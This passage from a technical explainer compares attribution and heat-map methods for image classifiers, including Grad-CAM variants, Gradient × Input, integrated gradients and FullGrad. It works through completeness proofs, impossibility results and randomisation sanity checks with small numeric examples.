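| Grad-CAM, positive derivatives only | 1.5 for both cells | (6, 1.5) |
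| Grad-CAM++ | 3/17 for both cells | (0.71, 0.18) |
| XGrad-CAM | −1/5 for both cells | (−0.8, −0.2) |
| HiResCAM | −1 and 3 | (−4, 3) |
| Layer-CAM | 0 and 3 | (0, 3) |

Grad-CAM++ has the same fault here as Grad-CAM, because any method with one positive weight per feature map ranks the first cell above the second. XGrad-CAM shows that the feature map as a whole counts against the class, but not that the second cell supports the class. Layer-CAM finds the supporting cell and drops the opposing one, but it can overstate a cell's support because negative products from some feature maps no longer offset positive products from others.

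### Measuring the weights instead

*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) sets one feature map at a time to zero and bases its weight on how far the class score falls. This directly measures the effect of removing the map, whereas a derivative describes the effect of a small change. In the two-cell example with a linear remainder, removing the feature map would raise the logit by 1, so its weight would be negative, as in XGrad-CAM.

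Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, intervene on the photograph instead. They stretch each feature map to the size of the photograph, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and multiply the photograph by it, so that only the region where the feature map is active stays visible. The masked photograph then goes through the network. With x for the photograph, Hₖ for the mask and b for a baseline image, the gain in the class score is

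Cₖ = S(c; x · Hₖ) − S(c; b),

and a softmax over the feature maps turns these gains into weights that add up to one.

Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid what they call false confidence, in which a feature map with a higher Grad-CAM weight contributes less to the output than one with a lower weight. They show one photograph in which three feature maps had weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, and the map with the highest weight raised the score least when only its region was visible. This example shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

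Both methods need a forward pass for each feature map, which means 512 passes for the last convolutional layer of VGG. Score-CAM also runs the network on darkened photographs unlike its training images, so its weights partly reflect how the network reacts to unfamiliar images. Because softmax weights are always positive, a feature map that counts against the class still adds to the final map. The result also depends on whether the weights are computed from logits or softmax values. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, Wang and colleagues found that Score-CAM's "cat" map covered both animals with logits and only the cat with softmax values.

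Measured weights solve the problem of estimating how much a feature map matters, but each method still applies one weight to every cell in the map. A better weight therefore can't fix the averaging failure, which concerns where in the map the evidence lies.

### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues' own remedy for the coarse grid was Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the output of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a modified backward pass that, at every ReLU, lets only positive gradients through to units that were active. Its output is sharp, at the photograph's full resolution, but looks almost identical for different classes. For a photograph of a tiger cat beside a dog, the Guided Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears and leaves out the dog.

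In a test with photographs containing two labelled classes, people who saw only the visualisation named the intended class 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right about half the time. The improvement presumably comes from the Grad-CAM factor, which removes the regions of the other class. The detail in the remaining region comes from guided backpropagation, so sharp stripes there are weak evidence that the network used the stripes to recognise that class.

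### What the final ReLU hides

The ReLU in step 5 discards every cell whose total is negative. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that users want to see what supports the class, and that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the photograph. Without the ReLU, the error in placing boxes on ImageNet photographs rose from 59.7% to 75.0%.

Discarding the negative values improves localisation, but those values may have been accurate. In the layer-wise relevance propagation maps of boats and water, sails that blocked the view of the sea had negative scores. If a convolutional network scored sails the same way, a Grad-CAM map could only show them as blank, like a patch of sky that made no difference. Selvaraju and colleagues show this negative evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging them. The map then marks regions whose removal should make the network more confident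 of the class.

The ReLU comes after the sum over feature maps, so a blank cell may contain strong evidence both for and against the class. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 also removes information about its overall strength. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, imperceptibly to a person, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a bright map does not indicate that the network assigns the class a high probability.

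### The choice of layer

Users can compute Grad-CAM at any convolutional layer, and an earlier layer gives a finer grid. In VGG, the second-to-last group of convolutional layers gives a 28 × 28 grid. A map from an earlier layer would also cover more of the network's computation.

Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" at successive layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, and found that the maps localised the cat less well the further the layer was from the output. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from early blocks failed to pick out the right animal. Neighbouring layers usually gave similar maps, with larger changes where the network reduces its spatial resolution. They explain that early layers respond to small local features, while late layers respond to parts of objects.

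The averaging probably makes this worse. A feature map in an early layer may respond to vertical edges anywhere in the image. An edge on the cat may support "tiger cat" while the same edge on a fence does not, but Grad-CAM gives both the same weight. In a late layer, a feature map that responds to cat faces is mostly active on cats, so a single weight does less harm. Layer-CAM uses local derivatives, so it can weight the two edges differently. *CAMBench-QR* (2025), a benchmark of such maps on images with QR codes, describes Layer-CAM as combining several layers to capture detail at different scales.

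At the input, the "feature maps" are the red, green and blue values of the photograph. Grad-CAM would give each colour one weight and add the weighted values, so the map for any class would be a black-and-white version of the photograph with some parts blacked out. HiResCAM would multiply each value by its own derivative, which is Gradient × Input.

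## Completeness, and how the two methods are related mathematically

CGI and Grad-CAM modify the same basic product at different depths of the network. Completeness is a useful property for comparing them. A map is complete if its scores add up to the logit, or to the difference between the logit and its value on a baseline input.

Researchers have looked for such provable properties partly because experiments on attribution maps are hard to interpret. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) report in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that no test they could think of showed whether a bad result came from unnatural images created by altering pixels, a faulty network, or a faulty attribution method. They instead listed properties that a good method should have and looked for a method that has them.

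### Why Gradient × Input is complete without biases

Take a ReLU network without biases and multiply every input value by the same positive number λ. All the weighted sums in the first layer grow by the factor λ. ReLU preserves the factor, because max(0, λz) = λ · max(0, z). Pooling preserves it too, since the largest or the average of several values scales with the values. Every later layer works the same way, so the logit f satisfies

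f(λx) = λ · f(x).

Now differentiate both sides with respect to λ. On the left, the chain rule gives the sum of xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ over all inputs, with the derivatives taken at λx. On the right, the derivative is f(x). Setting λ = 1 gives

Σⱼ xⱼ · ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ = f(x),

and the left side is the sum of the Gradient × Input scores. Gupta and Arora use this proof. The small network that illustrated layer-wise relevance propagation has no biases, and its scores of 1 and 0 do add up to its logit of 1.

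The proof requires the gradient to exist at x, which is true for almost every input. It also applies only to logits. Doubling the logits doesn't double the softmax probabilities, so scores computed from a probability may not add up to that probability.

### What biases do

Completeness fails when the network has biases, as in the earlier example of max(0, x − 10). For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3, the Gradient × Input score is 3, but the output is 2.

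A small change to the proof covers every ReLU network. If we multiply the biases by λ along with the inputs, the logit again grows by the factor λ, and differentiating gives

f(x) = Σⱼ xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ,

where the second sum runs over all the biases in the network. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved this formula. In the example, the bias contributes −1 × 1, and 3 − 1 = 2.

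Gradient × Input leaves out the second sum. Subtracting a constant can't correct for this, because the derivatives with respect to the biases depend on which units are active, so they differ between photographs and between classes. Many modern networks also use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales activations using averages recorded during training, and this adds further terms of the same kind. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

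Gupta and Arora observed the roughly linear relation between score sum and logit in VGG-19 from a plot for one randomly selected photograph, presumably with one point per class. They say there is no theory for it, and they treat Gradient × Input as approximately complete up to a scaling factor.

A scaling factor shared by all classes wouldn't matter, because CGI only compares classes with each other. An offset would be a bigger problem, because the paper's argument treats a pixel's score as a share of the class's total. If the line doesn't pass through the origin, a class with a logit near zero can have a large total, and the share loses its meaning. One photograph also isn't enough to show how much the relation varies between photographs.

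Even if the total were reliable, we could infer little from it about the individual scores. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) compares Gradient × Input with integrated gradients, a method that remains complete when there are biases, on the ImageNet validation photographs. The mean absolute relative difference was 97.8% in VGG-16, but only 0.4% in a VGG-16 trained without biases. The comparison shows that biases have a large effect on the scores, but not which map of the ordinary network is wrong, because integrated gradients is not a ground truth.

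### Three ways to restore the total

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

The sum of the integrands over all inputs is the rate at which f changes along the line, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). For ReLU(x − 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the derivative is 0 on the first third of the line and 1 on the rest. Its average is 2/3, so the score is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the output.

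A program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradients. The original proof assumes only that f is differentiable almost everywhere. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is not enough. The straight line could run along a crease where f has no gradient. A sufficient condition is that f has bounded steepness and a gradient at almost every point of the line.

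In a network without biases, the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, so averaging it along that line doesn't change it. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline therefore equals Gradient × Input. Hesse and colleagues proved this and suggested training networks without biases, so that one gradient computation can replace several hundred. Removing the biases lowered top-five accuracy on ImageNet from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG-16, from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, and from 92.56% to 91.12% for a version of ResNet-50.

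These losses are small, but, as with CAM, the user has to train a new network, and the map explains the new network, not the original. The new network also responds differently to changes in contrast. Multiplying every input value by 0.3 lowers a photograph's contrast and shrinks all the new network's logits by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same. When Hesse and colleagues lowered the contrast for an ordinary AlexNet, its accuracy dropped substantially. Gupta and Arora's reasoning about votes would start from exact totals in a network without biases, but their ImageNet experiments used VGG networks with biases.

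Srinivas and Fleuret give the biases their own scores. A convolutional layer adds the same bias at every position, so the terms bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ for one filter form a map with one value per position. The input and bias scores add up exactly to the logit.

However, the heat map that they call FullGrad is not complete. To make it, they take the absolute value of each of these maps, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it and add up the results, leaving out the biases of fully connected layers. Because it drops the signs, FullGrad did poorly on a task that involved turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by removing pixels, which requires knowing which pixels count for the 8 and which against the 3. Keeping the signs improved results on that task but worsened them in their tests on photographs.

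### From Gradient × Input to Grad-CAM

The proof of completeness applies at any layer. If we treat the last feature maps as the input to the layers that follow, the gradient × activation scores add up to the logit minus the bias terms of those later layers. Computing the map closer to the output therefore leaves out fewer bias terms. In a network without biases, the scores at the pixels and at the last convolutional layer both add up to the logit, and the two maps differ only in whether they divide it among the pixels or among that layer's activations.

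Suppose the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, as CAM requires. Every derivative gₖ(i) in a feature map is then wₖ(c)/Z, so their average αₖ is the same number, and

Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i) = Σₖ gₖ(i) · Aₖ(i).

In such a network, Grad-CAM before its ReLU is therefore identical to gradient × activation, and its cells add up to the class's logit minus its bias. Selvaraju and colleagues derive the constant gradient to show that Grad-CAM generalises CAM, and the link to gradient × activation follows from the same step.

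In the two-cell example for CAM, Grad-CAM gives (3, 0), which adds up to the logit of 3. If the second feature map is (0, 4) instead of (0, 2), the logit is 2 and the cells are (3, −1). The final ReLU turns them into (3, 0), which adds up to 3 instead of 2. Because ReLU removes only negative values, it can raise the total but never lower it.

In VGG, the ReLUs between the fully connected layers usually make the derivative vary from cell to cell. Gradient × activation still adds up to the logit minus the later bias terms, but Grad-CAM generally does not. For one feature map, the two totals differ by

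Σᵢ gₖ(i) · Aₖ(i) − Σᵢ αₖ · Aₖ(i) = Σᵢ (gₖ(i) − αₖ) · Aₖ(i),

which is Z times the covariance between the derivative and the activation across the cells. Grad-CAM's total is therefore wrong if a feature map tends to be active where its derivative is above or below average, unless the errors of different feature maps happen to cancel. In the example with activations (4, 1) and derivatives (−1, 3), gradient × activation has a total of −1, and Grad-CAM has a total of 5.

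We can now separate CGI from Grad-CAM in four steps:

- **Layer.** The move from the pixels to a late layer doesn't affect the total if the network has no biases.
- **Averaging.** Grad-CAM's averaging of the derivatives has no effect in a network with average pooling and one linear layer, but it changes the map in VGG.
- **ReLU.** Grad-CAM drops negative sums, while CGI can keep negative scores.
- **Competition.** Only CGI compares the chosen class with the others.

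Competition breaks completeness even in a linear model. In the worked example, class A's remaining scores summed to 3, although its logit was 4. The total can also exceed the logit if competition removes more negative score than positive. Gupta and Arora argue from their simulation with one competing class that some approximate form of completeness still holds.

| Method | Total of the scores | Complete? |
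|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | Logit minus all bias terms | Only without biases |
| CGI | The scores that survive competition | Generally not |
| Integrated gradients | Logit minus the baseline's logit | Yes |
| Full gradients (inputs and biases) | Logit | Yes |
| FullGrad heat map | No fixed relation to the logit | No |
| Gradient × activation | Logit minus the bias terms of later layers | Only if later layers have no biases |
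| XGrad-CAM before its ReLU | Same as gradient × activation | Only if later layers have no biases |
| Grad-CAM before its ReLU, with average pooling and one linear layer | Logit minus the class's bias | Yes, apart from that bias |
| Grad-CAM before its ReLU, in VGG | Differs by the covariance terms | Generally not |
| Standard Grad-CAM | At least the total before the ReLU | Generally not |

Rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1 for display destroys the total in every case.

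### A correct total with wrong entries

For a photograph given to VGG, completeness is a single equation on 150,528 scores. A method that assigned the whole logit to the top left pixel would satisfy it. XGrad-CAM is a less contrived case, because its total always matches that of gradient × activation, yet in the example above it misses the cell that supports the class.

Another problem is saturation, which gave the input of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) a Gradient × Input score of 0 at x = 2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 1, while the full-gradient method assigns the entire output to the outer bias and nothing to x. Both results are complete, but they differ on whether the input matters.

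A network without biases can't flatten out like this along the line from zero, since its output grows in proportion to the input. A single input can still saturate, however. For positive inputs, the function

min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

needs no biases. At (1, 3) its output is 1 and its derivatives are 1 and 0, so Gradient × Input gives (1, 0), a complete map. Yet setting x₂ to zero would reduce the output to zero. If x₁ measured the evidence for a hull and x₂ the evidence for a sail, the map would give no credit to a sail without which the network would not recognise the boat.

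Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives (1, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with the Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. That method gives each input 1/2, which also satisfies completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer over the other.

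### Zero-valued pixels and shifted inputs

Gradient × Input and CGI assign zero to zero-valued pixels even when those pixels affect the output, and integrated gradients does the same to values equal to its baseline. Completeness does not rule this out, because it constrains only the total and not how the total is divided. Grad-CAM also assigns zero to a cell where every feature map is zero, but that zero means the network detected none of the patterns those maps represent. In a VGG input, a zero only means that the colour value equals the training average.

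Whoever prepares the images chooses which pixel value counts as zero. Suppose we add a constant m to every input value and adjust the first layer's biases to cancel it. The network's activations, logits and gradients stay the same, except for effects at the image borders, where convolutional layers pad with zeros. But the Gradient × Input score of pixel j changes from xⱼgⱼ to (xⱼ + m)gⱼ.

If a handwritten digit has a background of 0 and strokes of 1, subtracting 1 from every value gives a background of −1 and strokes of 0. Every stroke pixel then scores zero, so only background pixels can have nonzero scores. Kindermans and colleagues proposed that a map should reflect the network's sensitivity, a requirement that is called input invariance, according to Srinivas and Fleuret. Gradient × Input violates it here because the shift did not change the network's sensitivity to any pixel.

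As long as xⱼ is not zero, the shift doesn't change the outcome of CGI's competition, because the size of xⱼ has no effect on it and a change of sign only swaps the rules for positive and negative scores. The scores that CGI displays still change with xⱼ and are zero where xⱼ is zero. Grad-CAM uses only the activations and gradients of a late layer, so its map stays the same apart from border effects.

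### What no complete map can do

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that completeness conflicts with another reasonable requirement, which they call weak dependence. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. Weak dependence requires the map to depend only on that region's linear function, so that all inputs in a region get the same map. The plain gradient meets this requirement.

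Their version of completeness is broader than the one about sums, because it requires only that someone with the map and the input can recover the output. Even so, a linear function of D inputs has D weights and a bias, while a map has only D scores, so different functions must share a map. Networks without biases are an exception, because the gradient and the input are enough to compute the logit.

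They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ if both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ if both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (10, 6) at the point (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The function is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at both points, yet x₂ gets the higher score at (1.5, 1.5). This happens because the scores include gradients along the whole path from the baseline, and x₂ has the larger gradient until the path reaches (1, 1).

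Bilodeau and colleagues ask what a user can infer from a complete map about the model's behaviour near the input. Suppose the user sees the score of one feature and has to decide whether raising the feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, where linear means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. It makes two assumptions:

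1. The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of feature values that the question is about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, the rates of correct answers for the worst model of each of the two kinds add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

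A one-dimensional example with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2 shows the idea behind the proof. Between 1.5 and 2.5, one model equals x − 2 and another equals 2 − x. Outside that range, we can extend both with straight lines so that each equals −1 at the baseline. Both equal 0 at the input, so any complete method gives x a score of 0 − (−1) = 1 in both models. But raising x slightly from 2 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

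Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages, in response to the objection that this is a worst case and that training doesn't produce arbitrary models. For the functions axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution and the baseline is suitable, any complete and linear attribution at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope more than a quarter of the time.

The theorem applies to integrated gradients and to SHAP, a popular method based on the same averaging over orders as Shapley–Shubik. It doesn't apply to CGI or standard Grad-CAM, because they aren't complete. It also doesn't apply to Gradient × Input, which isn't complete in networks with biases. Networks without biases fail the theorem's second assumption, because their output can't vary freely away from the input. For gradient × activation in a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the explained layers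 are linear, so the scores do show how the logit responds to each activation.

A method can escape the theorem and still be unreliable. The plain gradient also escapes it, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives correct answers to such questions for sufficiently small changes. But in their experiments on images, SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient and two other local methods all performed close to random guessing. The researchers trained ten convolutional networks on each of three collections of small images and computed maps for 20 images per network. For a sample of ten pixels, they asked whether raising the pixel's value would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the pixel.

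They did not test Gradient × Input, CGI or Grad-CAM. The questions were also about single pixels that changed by up to 10% of their range, whereas people usually use a heat map to see which regions matter. The result is strong evidence against using pixel scores to predict the effect of changing one pixel, but weaker evidence about whether a map highlights the boat or the water.

For questions this specific, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in the ten pixels of a watermark can change the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

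## Tests that change the model: random weights and shuffled labels

Completeness constrains the total of a map's scores, but it doesn't show whether the map depends on anything the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by changing the network and comparing its maps of the same image before and after. Part of their concern was that maps from some attribution methods looked strikingly like an edge detector's output for three photographs. An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, and it uses no network.

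### The two tests

The first test replaces learned weights with random ones. In the cascading version, the experimenter randomises the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, and computes a new map after each step until the whole network is random. In the other version, the experimenter randomises one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in the rest. A map that depends on the learned weights should change in both versions.

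Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3 for ImageNet photographs and randomised it in 17 blocks, including biases and batch normalisation. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, both trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothes. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

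The second test trains a new network on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Each of their networks memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of its training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones.

They used four measures of similarity:

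- the rank correlation of the scores, including their signs
- the rank correlation of the absolute scores
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps
- the correlation between histograms of edge directions in the two maps.

They computed the last two only for ImageNet. All four equal 1 for identical maps. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

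### What happened to Gradient × Input

On Inception v3, the Gradient × Input map of a junco still showed the bird's shape after the cascade had randomised several blocks. SSIM, the histogram measure and the rank correlation of absolute scores reflected this similarity to the original map. But the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

A four-pixel example reproduces this gap. Suppose the input is (0, 0, 1, 1), the trained network's gradient is (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, −0.4), and the randomised network's gradient is (−0.1, 0.4, −0.6, 0.3). The Gradient × Input scores are then (0, 0, 0.5, −0.4) and (0, 0, −0.6, 0.3). The rank correlation is 1 for the absolute scores and −1 for the signed scores. Over many random gradients, the signed correlation averages zero, but the absolute correlation stays high because both maps are zero wherever the input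 is zero.

In a review published with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a NIPS reviewer considered this special role of zero the main reason to avoid multiplying gradients by inputs. Zero means "no ink" in MNIST, but the reviewer saw no reason to treat black differently from grey or white in a photograph.

Convolution also helps preserve the shape, because it responds to edges even with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter and a ReLU, then adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. In a uniform area all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is constant, but it changes at an edge. The reviewer replied that such a network does little more than detect edges and add them up, so a map of edges may describe it correctly.

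When the labels were shuffled, many Gradient × Input scores changed sign, but the digit was still clearly visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. The same reviewer was not fully convinced by this test, because the features that help a network memorise an image may also help it classify the image. In that case, even a faithful map might change little.

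### What happened to Grad-CAM

Adebayo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM passes both tests. Its maps changed as they randomised the weights, and shuffled labels made the maps more disconnected. Yet Grad-CAM's SSIM on Inception v3 stayed among the highest, alongside guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two methods that failed the tests because their maps hardly changed. For a child's skeletal X-ray, the guided backpropagation maps from a trained and a random network were virtually indistinguishable.

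The formula for SSIM suggests why Grad-CAM might score so high. For the same patch in maps A and B, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is the mean of the patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Adebayo and colleagues used patches five pixels wide. An enlarged Grad-CAM map changes little over five pixels, so its variances are small. If C₂ is 0.001 and the covariance is zero, variances of 0.0001 make the second factor 0.83, while variances of 0.01 make it 0.05. SSIM can therefore be high for two smooth maps that have little to do with each other, and Grad-CAM's pass depends on which measure one trusts.

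Guided Grad-CAM's failure is less surprising, since its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation. But another NIPS reviewer suspected an error in the submitted version, because the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical to the guided backpropagation maps, even in a corner where the Grad-CAM factor was zero.

### CGI on a bird and a digit

Gupta and Arora designed CGI to pass these tests by keeping a score only where the chosen class has the most extreme one. Their evidence consists of the maps they display:

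| Network and method | Change to the network | Map without competition | Map with competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, Gradient × Input | One layer random | Bird visible, whichever layer | Almost blank, whichever layer |
| VGG-19, Gradient × Input | Cascade from the output layer | Bird visible after several blocks | Almost blank once the output layer is random |
| VGG-16, LRP | Cascade from the output layer | Bird visible after several blocks | Much of the bird's structure gone |
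| AlexNet on MNIST, Gradient × Input | Training on shuffled labels | Handwritten 3 visible | Structure of the 3 gone |

The AlexNet reached more than 98% accuracy on the shuffled training labels. For VGG-19 with one random layer, Gupta and Arora also displayed the absolute scores, and the CGI maps still went almost blank. They report no similarity scores or measure of localisation for any of these experiments, so they don't quantify the difference between CGI and Gradient × Input. They also tried replacing the logits with softmax outputs, but say only that this did not yield good methods.

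The displays show a large contrast between the methods, but not how much the result varies between photographs or random draws of the weights.

### Why the map goes blank

In a random network with k classes, CGI leaves the chosen class with close to 2/k of the input values, provided the scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The exact share is smaller, especially with few classes. All k scores for a value are negative with probability 2^−k, so the highest is positive with probability 1 − 2^−k. The chosen class has the highest score in 1/k of these cases. The rule for negative scores gives it the same chance again, so the expected share of values it keeps is

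(2/k) · (1 − 2^−k).

The chosen class keeps 75% of the input values when there are two classes, but the correction is negligible for ten or more. With VGG's thousand classes, it keeps about 0.2%, or 300 of the 150,528 values.

Randomising the final layer is enough to satisfy these assumptions. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden units, plus a bias, so the score of xⱼ for class c is

Rⱼ(c) = Σₘ wₘ(c) · xⱼ · ∂hₘ/∂xⱼ,

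where hₘ is a hidden unit and wₘ(c) is its weight for class c. If the new weights are independent and symmetric around zero, the scores of different classes are too, even if all the lower layers keep their learned weights. The first step of the cascade should therefore leave the CGI map almost blank. The later steps add little evidence, since the final layer stays random and the expected share remains the same.

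The experiments that randomise a single lower layer need a different explanation, because the final layer keeps its learned weights. Apart from ties, at most two classes can keep a score for the same input value, so with k classes the average class keeps at most 2/k of the values in any network, trained or random. The bird is visible in the trained network's map only because the predicted class keeps far more than the average. Randomising a lower layer probably reduces that class's share to roughly the average.

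The same limit applies to competitive LRP, where part of the bird remained visible. An average of 0.2% doesn't rule out that result, because a class can win a large area in one photograph and nothing in most others. The colour scale also affects how blank a map looks, because a few weak scores can look prominent if the software scales the colours to each map's largest score.

CGI's map therefore goes blank by construction when there are many classes and the chosen one has no advantage. This shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that it keeps the right pixels on a trained network. Suppose someone takes an edge detector's drawing and erases every pixel where the chosen class loses CGI's competition. The drawing would also go almost blank when the final layer is random, even though the strength of the remaining edges would not depend on the network. In general, sensitivity to change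 doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since people can alter maps substantially while the network's predictions stay almost the same.

The calculation also predicts that CGI may fail with few classes. In a classifier with separate logits for "boat" and "no boat", CGI would keep about three quarters of the scores if the final layer were random, and the photograph would probably still be recognisable. The AlexNet result depends less on this calculation, because AlexNet had ten classes and its final layer had learned to fit the shuffled labels. But Gupta and Arora show the result for only one digit.

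### When the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a sound method can fail the random-weight test because of the images the experimenter chose. An MNIST image contains only a digit on an empty background, so a random network may respond to the digit, just as a trained network should. If the maps for both networks show the digit, both maps may be correct.

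They describe the task as a confounder, a common cause that distorts the comparison between two other quantities. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter explains. They therefore built tasks where a trained network should rely on something different from what a random network responds to.

In one task, the network had to tell complete digits from digits missing their bottom half. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. The example maps marked the correct object for each network. The last task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. After further training, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps had positive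 scores only on the relevant photograph, while a random network's maps had them on both.

Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed on these tasks, as did the plain gradient. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that failing the test shows that, for some combinations of method and task, the network's architecture alone can produce something that looks like an explanation, not that the method is generally insensitive to the weights.

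Yona and Greenfeld did not test Gradient × Input. Their argument helps it less than it helps guided backpropagation, because an MNIST digit can remain visible in Gradient × Input maps even if the gradient is pure noise.

### Noise scores well, and random networks keep old features

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a problem with the similarity measures. They proved that, for fixed patch means and non-negative covariances, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Unrelated noise achieves this, and the same is true for rank correlation. In Adebayo and colleagues' own comparisons, two maps of Gaussian noise had an average SSIM of 0.0002, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would score almost perfectly.

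This matters for Gradient × Input because gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise. The method's signed rank correlation may have fallen to zero partly because its scores are noisy, not only because it depends on the learned weights. Binder and colleagues tried replacing SSIM with a normalised squared difference, but that measure also favours noise.

They also object to the cascade itself, because the lower layers still detect what they learned to detect while only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the photograph, no layer above them can use it, so a faithful map should leave that part blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper part of VGG-16, the LRP maps still marked details such as the outline of a fish, and still ignored a lake surface and grass.

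Strongly active units also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit has new random weights with a mean of zero, and receives ten large activations and ten small ones, with each large one at least ten times as large as each small one. If the large activations together make a positive contribution, the small ones together match or exceed it in at most about 3% of draws. This advantage shrinks when small activations far outnumber large ones. With a hundred times as many, the bound rises to 25%.

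Some networks also contain skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits remained correlated with their old values and the LRP map barely changed. They consider this the right result, because the network's behaviour had not changed much either.

Binder and colleagues did not include Grad-CAM, but a similar argument applies to it. Inception v3 ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so randomising that layer gives Grad-CAM random weights αₖ but leaves the feature maps Aₖ unchanged. Before the final ReLU, the value at cell i is Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i), and its variance over random draws is proportional to Σₖ Aₖ(i)², so cells with strong activations, which may well be on the bird, tend to have the largest positive or negative values. The map still marks the bird if the values there happen to be positive,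 but the ReLU removes it if they are negative, so how much a single Grad-CAM map changes depends partly on the random draw.

Binder and colleagues also compared this test with one that covers the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than Gradient × Input when they randomised the network but clearly better when they blurred the image. They acknowledge that blurring is an imperfect criterion, because it also produces unnatural images, but conclude that randomisation should only be used to check whether the weights affect the map, not to rank the methods that pass. They also favour keeping the signs of the scores, citing a note by Sundararajan and Taly in which integrated gradients passes the cascade with signed scores after failing with absolute ones.

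### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two modifications in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. To reduce noise in the maps, the Smooth version adds random noise to the image 50 times, averages the resulting maps for each network, and compares the averages. It also randomises the network from the input upwards, so the learned early features disappear first.

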